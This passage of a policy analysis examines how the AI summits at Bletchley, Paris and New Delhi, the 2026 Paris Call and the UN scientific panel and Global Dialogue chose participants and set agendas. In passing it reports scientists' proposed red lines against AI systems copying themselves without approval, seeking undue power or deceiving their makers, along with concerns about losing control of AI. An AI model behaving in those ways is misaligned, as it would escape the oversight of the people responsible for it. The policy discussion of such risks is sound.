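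They compare four ways of choosing participants: the host decides, members qualify under fixed criteria, a permanent core adds guests, or every country may come. They think open access makes a summit more legitimate but risks weaker results and a very broad agenda. They recommend two tracks. Track 1 would negotiate on advanced AI among a core group of governments, with the main companies as possible observers. Track 2 would discuss uses of AI in the public interest among a wider group invited by the host or the core group's committee.

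Their tentative list for Track 1 has 16 members:

| At Bletchley and on the proposed core list | At Bletchley but not on the proposed core list |
|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States | Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine |

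The proposal would settle China's awkward position by giving it a full seat, but it would remove every African and Latin American government that signed the Bletchley Declaration from the drafting group. The memo's justification is that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions on AI. That is a reason not to repeat those institutions' work, but it does not help a country concerned about the advanced models that Track 1 would discuss. A poor country would also find it difficult to meet the criteria, which include AI capability and the presence of leading developers.

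The memo recommends that three successive hosts plan the agenda together, as countries holding the EU Council presidency do over 18 months. A Track 1 committee would keep a multi-year roadmap, and the host would control the Track 2 agenda. This would make it harder for one government to drop an unfinished promise. For example, a follow-up on companies' frameworks could stay on the agenda whoever was hosting.

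However, hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables", meaning its texts and announcements. A host could therefore leave a subject on the roadmap and still make sure nothing came of it. The paper accepts some of this risk to keep hosts interested, since heads of government put more effort into an event they can shape. It also warns that a steering committee with outside members can fail if those members are "merely token participants". Civil society groups had made a similar complaint about Bletchley.

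## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: larger AI summits and the private safety meetings around them

France and India hosted the next two summits. Both used the host's control over topics and guests to move the agenda away from the frontier risks Britain had focused on, and both let in far more people. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), an article for the American think tank Brookings Institution, puts attendance at about 100 in Bletchley Park, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. The extra guests had little say over the main texts, and much of the detailed talk about safety moved to smaller meetings outside the official programme.

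| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could attend | Invited guests | Invited guests, with a week of events around the summit | The public, except on the leaders' day |
| Host's main emphasis | Risks from frontier AI | Innovation, investment and AI in the public interest | Access to AI, sovereignty and development |
| Countries that signed the main text | 28 | 57 | More than 90 |
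| United States | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| China | Signed | Signed | Signed |

### Paris: five working groups

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Five working groups prepared it, on AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, more than 700 stakeholders took part in these groups, and the organisers also consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. India, the next host, co-chaired the summit and had a seat in every group, so it already knew the agenda from helping to prepare it.

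According to the Paris press kit, the organisers chose private and civil society guests partly for their "commitment to the action promoted by the Summit". For its own earlier summit, Britain had looked for people who had already thought about frontier AI. Both criteria favoured guests who accepted the host's view of the subject, although France applied its criterion to ten times as many people.

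The governance group met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, according to its co-chairs in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Its task was to find points of consensus for a map of the fields and needs of AI governance. Civil society held about a fifth of the places, which gave campaigners much better access than they had at Bletchley.

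### A leaked draft that hardly changed

The week before the summit, the newsletter Transformer published a draft of the leaders' statement, dated 30 January, in *Leaked*. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which France released on 11 February, has almost the same wording. Its main additions are the number of countries represented, which the draft left as "XX", and the names of the nine founding members of a new platform for public interest AI.

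EU governments approved the text before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that a written vote ran from 5 February to 19:09 on 6 February, with every delegation in favour. All 27 EU members are on the final list of 57 countries, so France had secured nearly half of the signatures four days before leaders arrived.

One sentence in the leaders' statement changed between versions. In a copy that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, participants "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the leaked draft and the final statement, they only take note of discussions in other international forums. The governance group had spent seven months on its map, but the final statement does not mention it. The three versions do not show who wanted the change.

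The consultations may have had more effect on energy. The signatories welcomed an observatory, run with the International Energy Agency, to study AI's energy use. Nick Moës, director of the policy organisation The Future Society, told Transformer that this matched recommendations his organisation had received in a consultation before the summit. France could have planned the observatory anyway, but outsiders had at least proposed it before it appeared in the text. Guests who spoke in the conference hall on 10 February had no comparable chance to influence the text.

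### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

A British spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and criticised countries that wanted burdensome regulation.

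The best account of what the United States wanted is second-hand. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls a report in The Times that the Americans had set three conditions. The statement was not to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If The Times was right, France met one of the three, since the final text leaves out existential risk but has a passage on energy and the environment and refers repeatedly to UN bodies. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that many people also blamed the statement's language about diversity and inclusivity for the US refusal to sign.

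France had some warning that the United States and Britain might not sign. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing such a draft would not be in the new US administration's interests, and that Britain should then consider declining too. Meeting both governments' objections would have been difficult, because Britain wanted more on governance and security while the United States reportedly wanted less on several subjects. France also did not need to meet them, because no country's refusal could stop it from publishing a coalition text.

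CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories. The published list includes Estonia twice and has 57 different countries, along with the EU, several international organisations and a few private bodies such as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 signed again. The other six, Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, are missing from the Paris list. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that Britain and the United States had the strongest technical expertise on major AI security problems and were home to most of the leading companies. A safety promise without those two countries would have had limited reach even if France had written one.

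### What the Paris statement promised

The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and said they would keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". They did not mention the thresholds for severe risk that governments had agreed in Seoul to work on before Paris, or set a new date for them. Transformer quoted Bradley as saying that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing.

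The other promises were modest but easier to check, because outsiders can see whether the public interest AI platform, the energy observatory and a planned network of observatories on jobs exist. The statement includes no deadlines or budgets, and the observatories commit the signatories only to studying the problems. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, called the statement a "wasted opportunity", while Moës thought the platform was promising and the energy observatory was an important step forward.

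Safety frameworks from the companies that had signed up in Seoul were due by the Paris summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on these frameworks and on emerging security threats in hotels around the city. The summit relegated discussion of the International AI Safety Report, which Bletchley's participants had commissioned, to a back room. Companies that had missed the deadline therefore faced little official pressure. The summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer, so this was probably deliberate.

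An article published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, was more favourable, calling Paris a success that had clarified the debate and moved it from safety towards innovation and the public good. It accepted that the lack of American and British signatures could look like a diplomatic failure.

### New Delhi: a public summit with a closed day

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), which the London think tank Chatham House wrote during the event, reports that officials had expected about a quarter of a million visitors. It describes queues for sessions and delegates flagging down buggies to cross the site. The programme had seven themes, which India called chakras, including science, human capital, and safe and trusted AI.

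Outsiders also had more ways to contribute beforehand. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) lists working groups that published their results, expert engagement groups, and officially accredited events run by other organisations. Hickok and colleagues work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies and rights groups, and for a research centre at National Law University Delhi. They ran a side event with more than 400 participants, so they know the preparations well but also have an interest in a larger role for groups like theirs.

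On 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives, the organisers did not admit civil society groups. Photographers took pictures of Modi holding hands with a row of chief executives. Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House's science office, contrasted the restrictions with the open access on other days, according to Alanoca and Okolo. Nelson also pointed out that the dates clashed with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Nelson made these remarks in a far-off room during the last session of the last day.

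More than 90 countries, including the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration. It covered national sovereignty over AI, wider access to computing and other resources, and support for innovation that suits local needs. Hickok and colleagues say many people welcomed this focus, but found that the declaration fell short on human rights and did not set up a way to track whether signatories carried out its voluntary commitments. The other initiatives that governments and companies announced in New Delhi were also voluntary, and most were at an early stage a month later.

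Safety was one theme among many in both texts, and neither set a limit on AI models' capabilities. The Paris statement is slightly easier to check because it names the nine countries behind its main project. The New Delhi declaration has the advantage that both leading AI powers accepted it. The word "sovereignty" may have helped win their support, since Hickok and colleagues observe that the White House and American companies now use it to sell their own products. Governments also risk very little by signing a declaration that has no monitoring system.

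### Access or influence

The hosts had a serious argument for moving the agenda away from frontier risk. Britain had chosen that focus, and the governments that shared its concern were mostly rich or had AI companies of their own. According to France's press kit, people consulted across the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI, and emerging and developing countries strongly wanted access to services and skills. More than 80 per cent of the world's people live in what Hickok and colleagues call the Global Majority, roughly the countries outside the rich West. A government whose schools and clinics have no AI tools may reasonably care more about getting them than about the risks of frontier models.

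The growing number of signatures fits both this argument and the four-state model, in which a less demanding text satisfies more states, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Access and safety are also compatible. Alanoca and Okolo argue that a government gains little sovereignty by building critical infrastructure on a private company's system that it cannot audit. Such a government would need the independent testing that the safety agenda was meant to provide.

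Critics of the summits mostly accept that the agenda needed to change. They object that organisers invited civil society groups to speak but kept them away from the text. Thousands of people took part, but almost none had access to the drafting. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox" and write that New Delhi's terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted".

Most of the evidence for this is testimony from people who were there. A better test would compare the New Delhi working groups' published results with the declaration, much as the leaked draft can be compared with the final text for Paris. If the groups' proposals reappeared in the declaration, their members had more influence than the critics believe. But the closed leaders' day would still have given them little chance to defend a proposal that officials had dropped.

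Wider attendance also did little to ensure that each summit followed up on the promises of the previous one. The series has no secretariat and no agreed agenda beyond the next meeting. Hickok and colleagues learned only in New Delhi that Switzerland will host the 2027 summit in Geneva, and they worry that groups from poorer countries will find it harder to attend. Alanoca and Okolo ask for travel support and a role for civil society in designing the agenda.

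### Where the safety talk went

Fringe events have become more formal as the official agenda has moved to other topics. Alanoca and Okolo list several held around the New Delhi summit, including AI Safety Connect. The French group CeSIA helped run a workshop there on defining unacceptable AI risks, according to its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. Nobody had to take notice of these events, but three other gatherings had enough senior scientists or official backing to have some chance of influencing governments.

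The first was a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which opened on 6 February 2025 at the OECD's Paris headquarters. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the speakers. The conference produced talks, research papers and an appeal to policymakers, but the appeal could hardly affect the summit's statement because EU governments finished approving that text on the evening the conference opened. The association met again in February 2026, a week after the New Delhi summit. Chatham House expected scientists from many countries, including China, to attend and thought the meeting would benefit from having no national prestige at stake.

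Singapore's government convened the scientists itself. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there while many researchers were in the city for a large machine learning conference. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides the research into assessing a system's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of them after release. It lists research questions and contains no commitments by governments or companies. The clearest sign of its use is that campaigners cited it in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal to governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. More than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations signed the appeal.

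The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the most private of the three. Small groups of senior Chinese and Western scientists have met in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since October 2023. They publish a joint statement each time but keep the discussion private.

In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed five red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do any of these. In Venice that September, the scientists proposed agreements between countries on handling AI emergencies, a system in which developers would have to demonstrate that their models were safe, and research on how countries could verify each other's claims.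 In Shanghai in July 2025, participants again asked developers for safety assurances and governments for verifiable red lines.

One phrase from these talks also appears in an official text. The Beijing scientists rejected AI that copies itself "without explicit human approval", and two months later in Seoul, ministers used the same words when they described AI that replicates and adapts on its own as a possible severe risk. Officials may have taken the phrase from the scientists, or both may have drawn on language already common among safety researchers, some of whom also advised governments. China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, so even if officials borrowed the phrase directly, that would show influence on only one side of the dialogue.

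Bengio took part in the dialogues, led the scientific report that came out of Bletchley, and later founded LawZero, an AI safety organisation. Scientists like him who attend private meetings and serve on official panels can carry ideas between them, though outsiders can rarely tell which meeting an idea came from.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded from the Paris summit that safety and security needed their own processes, and that combining them with questions of diversity and social harm would weaken the results of both. Chatham House similarly recommends working out solutions in small expert or regional meetings before taking them to large summits. Hickok and colleagues instead want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together on "mingled tracks".

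This disagreement depends partly on the task. Specialists can probably design a better test for dangerous biological knowledge in a small meeting than in a large one. But they have no special authority on how much of that risk a society should accept, and Chatham House itself warns that small meetings can reproduce existing inequalities of power.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron tried a small meeting next, inviting practitioners, researchers and industry figures to the Élysée for talks on AI safety on 9 November 2026, as Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported three days earlier. About 50 people took part, some by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

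The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) appeared the same evening. It refers to "today's discussions" and the consensus they revealed, but officials must have drafted most of it beforehand. Small changes continued until late. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, and the French and Dutch copies add "verification".

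France had changed its position considerably in 21 months. Its 2025 summit had pushed safety to the margins, whereas the signatories of the Call want to reduce risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and from "loss of control" of AI. They credit the commitments companies made in Seoul and a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 with laying the groundwork, and do not mention the Paris or New Delhi summits. The smaller guest list may have made it easier to focus on safety, but the same president could presumably have put safety on the agenda of a large summit too.

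Six countries signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Four research and civil society groups also backed it, among them LawZero and AI Safety Connect, which had organised side talks in New Delhi. The United States did not sign, although Bessent was present, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

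The strongest wording is on compliance. Signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. But the standards are those that national authorities have "established or recognized", so the promise adds little where a government has none. The table lists the main promises in the full text, from Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

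| Promise | Who made it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Policymakers, researchers and developers | Whether a framework appears, though it has no due date |
| Publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public repository | All signatories | Whether the repository exists; signatories decide which results are sensitive |
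| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | What a company publishes, but not what it leaves out |
| Support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practice | Developers | Very little, since a company can carry on as before |
| Install ways to shut down models under their control, including during training | Developers | Nothing without an inspection, which the Call does not require |
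| Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Policymakers | Whether each government opens one |

The signatories commit in general terms to sharing information and early warnings about serious incidents, but in detail they only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A company that hid an accident could therefore easily argue that it had broken no specific promise. The Call sets no common risk limits, which is one reason CeSIA, the group behind the workshop on unacceptable risks in New Delhi, said it lacked force. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it also has no deadline.

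The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, release models that users can download and run on their own computers, and the companies cannot switch off those copies. The developers acknowledge that users can also strip out a model's safeguards. They say they want to address this danger while keeping the benefits of open release, but do not say how.

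The Call remained open to new signatories. By 10 November the Dutch government's list had grown to nine countries with the addition of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It had nine companies, because the Japanese firm Sakana AI was no longer listed. The Dutch page doesn't explain the change, which may be clerical, as the page also omits the civil society groups. Sierra Leone became the only African government on the list, but it joined a text that others had already published, so it gained the third step of inclusion without the second.

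Britain, which refused to sign in 2025, will have some influence over what happens next because it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reports that Britain will put AI at the top of the agenda and try to advance work on international standards. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the standards that the Call does not specify would need the agreement of the two governments that did not sign it.

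## The United Nations: an AI advisory body, a scientific panel and an open dialogue

Only nine governments had signed the Paris Call a day after its release, while the United Nations has 193 member states, each with one vote in the General Assembly. But the UN's main work on AI began with a small group that Secretary-General António Guterres chose himself. Governments then spent eight months, mostly in closed meetings, turning two of the group's proposals into a scientific panel and an annual conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

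### The advisory body and the countries left out

Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. He asked governments and the public for nominations, then picked 39 people from 33 countries, including officials, company executives, academics and campaigners. They served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

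The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI deliberated in private. Outsiders could comment on its December 2023 interim report, join specialist discussions and send written submissions, of which the body received more than 250. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. The report represents a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. This probably helped a large and mixed group finish within a year, but outsiders cannot tell who disagreed about what, or which submissions changed the text.

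The advisory body's best-known finding concerns participation in seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the Bletchley Declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Seven countries, the members of the G7, had taken part in all of them, and 118 countries had taken part in none. Those 118 included 44 of Africa's 54 countries and no countries from the UN's group of Western European and other states.

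This was a strong argument for a forum open to everyone, although the count is only a rough measure. It leaves out a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by the UN agency UNESCO and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which nearly every state had a chance to negotiate. It also counts a country that signed a finished text the same as one that helped write it, so it probably understates the gap in influence.

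The advisory body made seven proposals. It considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being.

| Proposal | What became of it |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly created it in 2025 |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | The General Assembly created it in 2025, but once a year |
| A global fund for AI | Guterres was still proposing a fund for capacity-building in November 2026 |
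| An exchange on AI standards, a network for capacity-building, a framework for data, and an AI office in the UN secretariat | The 2025 resolution created none of them |

Governments took up the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The compact left the details for later negotiations.

### Twelve sessions for governments and two for everyone else

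In November 2024 the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, asked the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, to lead these negotiations as "co-facilitators", who run informal consultations and write the drafts. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists 12 sessions that they held with governments between January and June 2025, and two with other organisations, on 18 February and 2 April. Organisations could also send written comments for three weeks in February. According to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025), the two sessions with other organisations lasted a couple of hours each.

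The co-facilitators published each draft, so readers can see when the text changed, but it is harder to find out who wanted the changes. In a letter of 4 June, the co-facilitators told delegations that the second revision combined edits from governments with their own "bridging proposals" on points where governments disagreed, but did not say which were which (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025).

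| Draft, 2025 | Who would choose the panel | What governments would agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The secretary-general would appoint 20 experts, and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers | Nothing; the co-chairs would write a summary |
| First revision, 15 May | An independent committee, half of it nominated by governments, would appoint 40 members | A declaration, in years when the Dialogue met in New York |
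| Second revision, 4 June | The secretary-general would propose 40 names for the Assembly to appoint | No separate resolution on AI governance |
| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two members per nationality | A separate Assembly resolution before a review in 2027 |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, but with the limit of two applying to employers and other affiliations | A negotiated declaration |
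| Adopted text, 26 August | The same, with both limits and "due consideration" for governments' nominees | "Common understandings", after consultations |

The first revision came closest to what supporters of an independent panel wanted. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, describes an appointment committee of 20 members. The secretary-general would have picked ten, and a new "Plenary on AI" would have elected the other ten from governments' nominees. This plenary, a permanent body of the Assembly, would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work.

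By 4 June, after three closed readings in late May, the second revision of the draft resolution had dropped both the committee and the plenary. It also made the panel's reports "non-prescriptive", meaning that they could not tell governments what to do, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The revision no longer named the three UN bodies that were to staff the panel and the Dialogue, and it asked the secretary-general to find support "within existing resources". Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks, called the second revision a "clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025).

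Campaigners had last met the co-facilitators two months earlier, when the text was still the zero draft. Two days after that session, a group of organisations sent a joint letter with further comments (ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025)). The letter may have helped bring about the appointment committee, since Global Partners Digital welcomed the idea, but nobody outside government was present when the committee was dropped.

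The exclusion of military AI appeared at about the same time. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists it as new on 24 June, but Global Partners Digital had already criticised it on 17 June, pointing out that many systems have both civilian and military uses, so the exclusion might leave out some of the most worrying ones.

### Who asked for what

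In June the G77 and China, for whom Kenya negotiated throughout, said they could not support the draft resolution. The group wanted more help for developing countries in writing their own AI policies and stressed that governments should have the leading role. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution, the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) listed what the group had pressed for: capacity-building, "meaningful participation in nomination processes", "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and continuity under governments' control.

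The promise of "due consideration" for governments' nominees is in the adopted text but not in the fourth revision, so the group seems to have gained this at the very end. According to Rahimi-Midani, Iran wanted more and declared that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and other governments quietly agreed. The EU said it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. The result lies between these positions, because the secretary-general draws up the list, governments may put forward names, and the Assembly appoints the members.

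The biggest late change concerned what the Dialogue would lead to. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) announced the final stage of the negotiations and placed the fourth revision under a silence procedure, which meant the text would count as agreed unless a delegation objected before 1:00 pm the next day. The Assembly adopted a different text 40 days after the announcement, so a delegation presumably objected. The official calendar ends on 17 July, and the co-facilitators' letters do not identify an objector.

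Governments gave up the plan for a negotiated declaration in those weeks. Under the UN (2025) draft of 17 July, they would have held "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration" on priorities for AI governance, which companies and campaign groups could also endorse. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead hold "consultations to agree on common understandings". Other organisations can contribute but will have no declaration to endorse. The common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, due during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

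### Why the co-chairs write a summary

Each Dialogue produces only a summary by its two co-chairs. The summary was in the zero draft and stayed in every revision, while plans for an accompanying negotiated text were repeatedly scaled back. The idea of a full Assembly resolution on AI governance "proved to be a contentious point", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

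Governments had practical reasons to prefer a summary. Negotiating a text among 193 delegations takes months, and the resolution gives the Dialogue at most two days a year. A summary doesn't require governments to promise anything, and none of them can block it. The co-chairs can also record disagreements that a consensus text would have to leave out or state vaguely.

Some campaigners also wanted to avoid a text negotiated only by governments. Global Partners Digital asked that the Dialogue "stay away from purely state negotiated outcomes", because governments do not normally let other organisations take part in the drafting. The G77, however, had asked for a clear outcome. The summary best suited governments that wanted no commitments, followed by the campaigners and then the G77.

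The co-chairs also have a great deal of freedom in writing the summary. The first revision of the resolution would have required them to consult governments and other participants on it. The adopted version dropped that requirement, so the co-chairs, two ambassadors, decide which views count as common ground.

### Picking the panel

The resolution asked Guterres to publish criteria, open a call for candidates and recommend 40 people for their expertise, with a balance of regions, disciplines and genders. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and UN employees could not serve. Members have three-year terms. They sit in a personal capacity, as the advisory body's members did, but unlike with that body, the Assembly had to approve their appointment.

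The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, Newsday reported. A US diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate". Russia, China and US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Seventy-two member states did not vote.

The Assembly had created the panel without a vote six months earlier. If appointing its members had also required consensus, the United States could have blocked the appointments, but holding a vote prevented this, as it had at Codex. The panel does not need anyone to obey it, but it needs information about the most advanced models, and most of the companies that have it are American. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Britain told the Assembly that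 trust in the panel's independence was essential if governments were to use its reports.

The panel chose Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as its co-chairs. Its first report, in July 2026, found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling these agents lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence. The resolution also requires the panel's summary report to be non-prescriptive.

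### Geneva: who set the themes and who spoke

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside ITU's annual AI for Good conference. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They had to identify the main topics, but the resolution had already listed seven, from safe AI systems to open-source software. They grouped these into four clusters: AI's opportunities and implications, AI divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Much of the agenda had therefore been set during the closed talks of 2025.

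The co-chairs consulted widely, receiving more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Diplomats also discussed the agenda in smaller settings. The ambassadors of Kenya and South Korea and a senior British diplomat co-hosted a breakfast meeting on 5 February at the UN Foundation's New York office, according to the charity's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). Ambassadors, UN officials, companies and civil society groups attended, and they agreed that the agenda had to be "selective and phased". The agenda's four clusters covered nearly everything the resolution had listed, so the meeting had little visible effect on this point.

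Sources differ on how many people took part in the Geneva meeting. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and 163 countries, and an account of a talk with the co-chairs three weeks after the meeting gives 2,200 from over 100 countries. Some of these figures may count registrations and others attendance. By any of these counts, the meeting drew people from far more countries than the Bletchley summit.

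Speaking time was scarce. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments a two-hour plenary segment on the first day, followed by one hour for everyone else. At three minutes each, 40 of the 170 governments and 20 of the more than 1,000 other organisations could speak. Governments could also publish written statements. There were further sessions on each cluster, some of them in parallel. A government and another organisation were to co-chair each session, and speakers were to sign up in advance. This gave other organisations a formal role in running the discussions, which they never had in the negotiations on the resolution.

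### Around the Dialogue

Several smaller gatherings took place around the two-day Dialogue. Immediately after it, the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi, which had run a side event in New Delhi, hosted people from civil society, companies, universities and international organisations at the UN's Geneva headquarters. Both co-chairs answered questions. The participants then split into groups under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), they asked for more transparency about how the Dialogue's agenda and inputs are shaped. They could reach the co-chairs before the summary was finished, but not before the debate.

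Company executives had a separate route to heads of state through the AI for Good Global Commission, which held its first meeting on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. The head of ITU launched it with Rwanda's president and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its stated priority is to reach the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The commission cannot change the Dialogue's summary, but its members can talk to presidents at more length than a three-minute plenary slot allows.

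At the opening, Guterres proposed a pledge on AI and child safety, telling delegates, "No child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI." The pledge was his own idea and did not come out of the Dialogue's discussions.

### Access before safety

Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group in the consultations to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. According to IISD, Guterres named four priorities in Geneva: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asked for financing and measurable progress.

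The EJIL: Talk! article found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the G77 and China's statement, or in those of Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked about adoption and economic growth. Few statements offered a way to stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. The recurring theme was access to the technology and the ability to set conditions for it.

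An omission in a short speech is weak evidence of what a government thinks. One statement that omits human rights, for instance, hardly shows that Japan is indifferent to them. The ranking is better evidence because it comes from a structured consultation, although it gives little indication of how strongly governments held their views.

The order also makes sense because few governments host a company that trains frontier models, so most can do little about how developers build them. They can, however, improve their own officials' ability to test a system or respond to an attack. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in November that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to security incidents and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). For a country without such a team,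 capacity-building is a large part of safety.

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They found four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The summary also covers children's protection and human rights, but it doesn't bind any government. By the first of the two measures, the only result that outsiders can check is therefore the next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

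### Bridgetown

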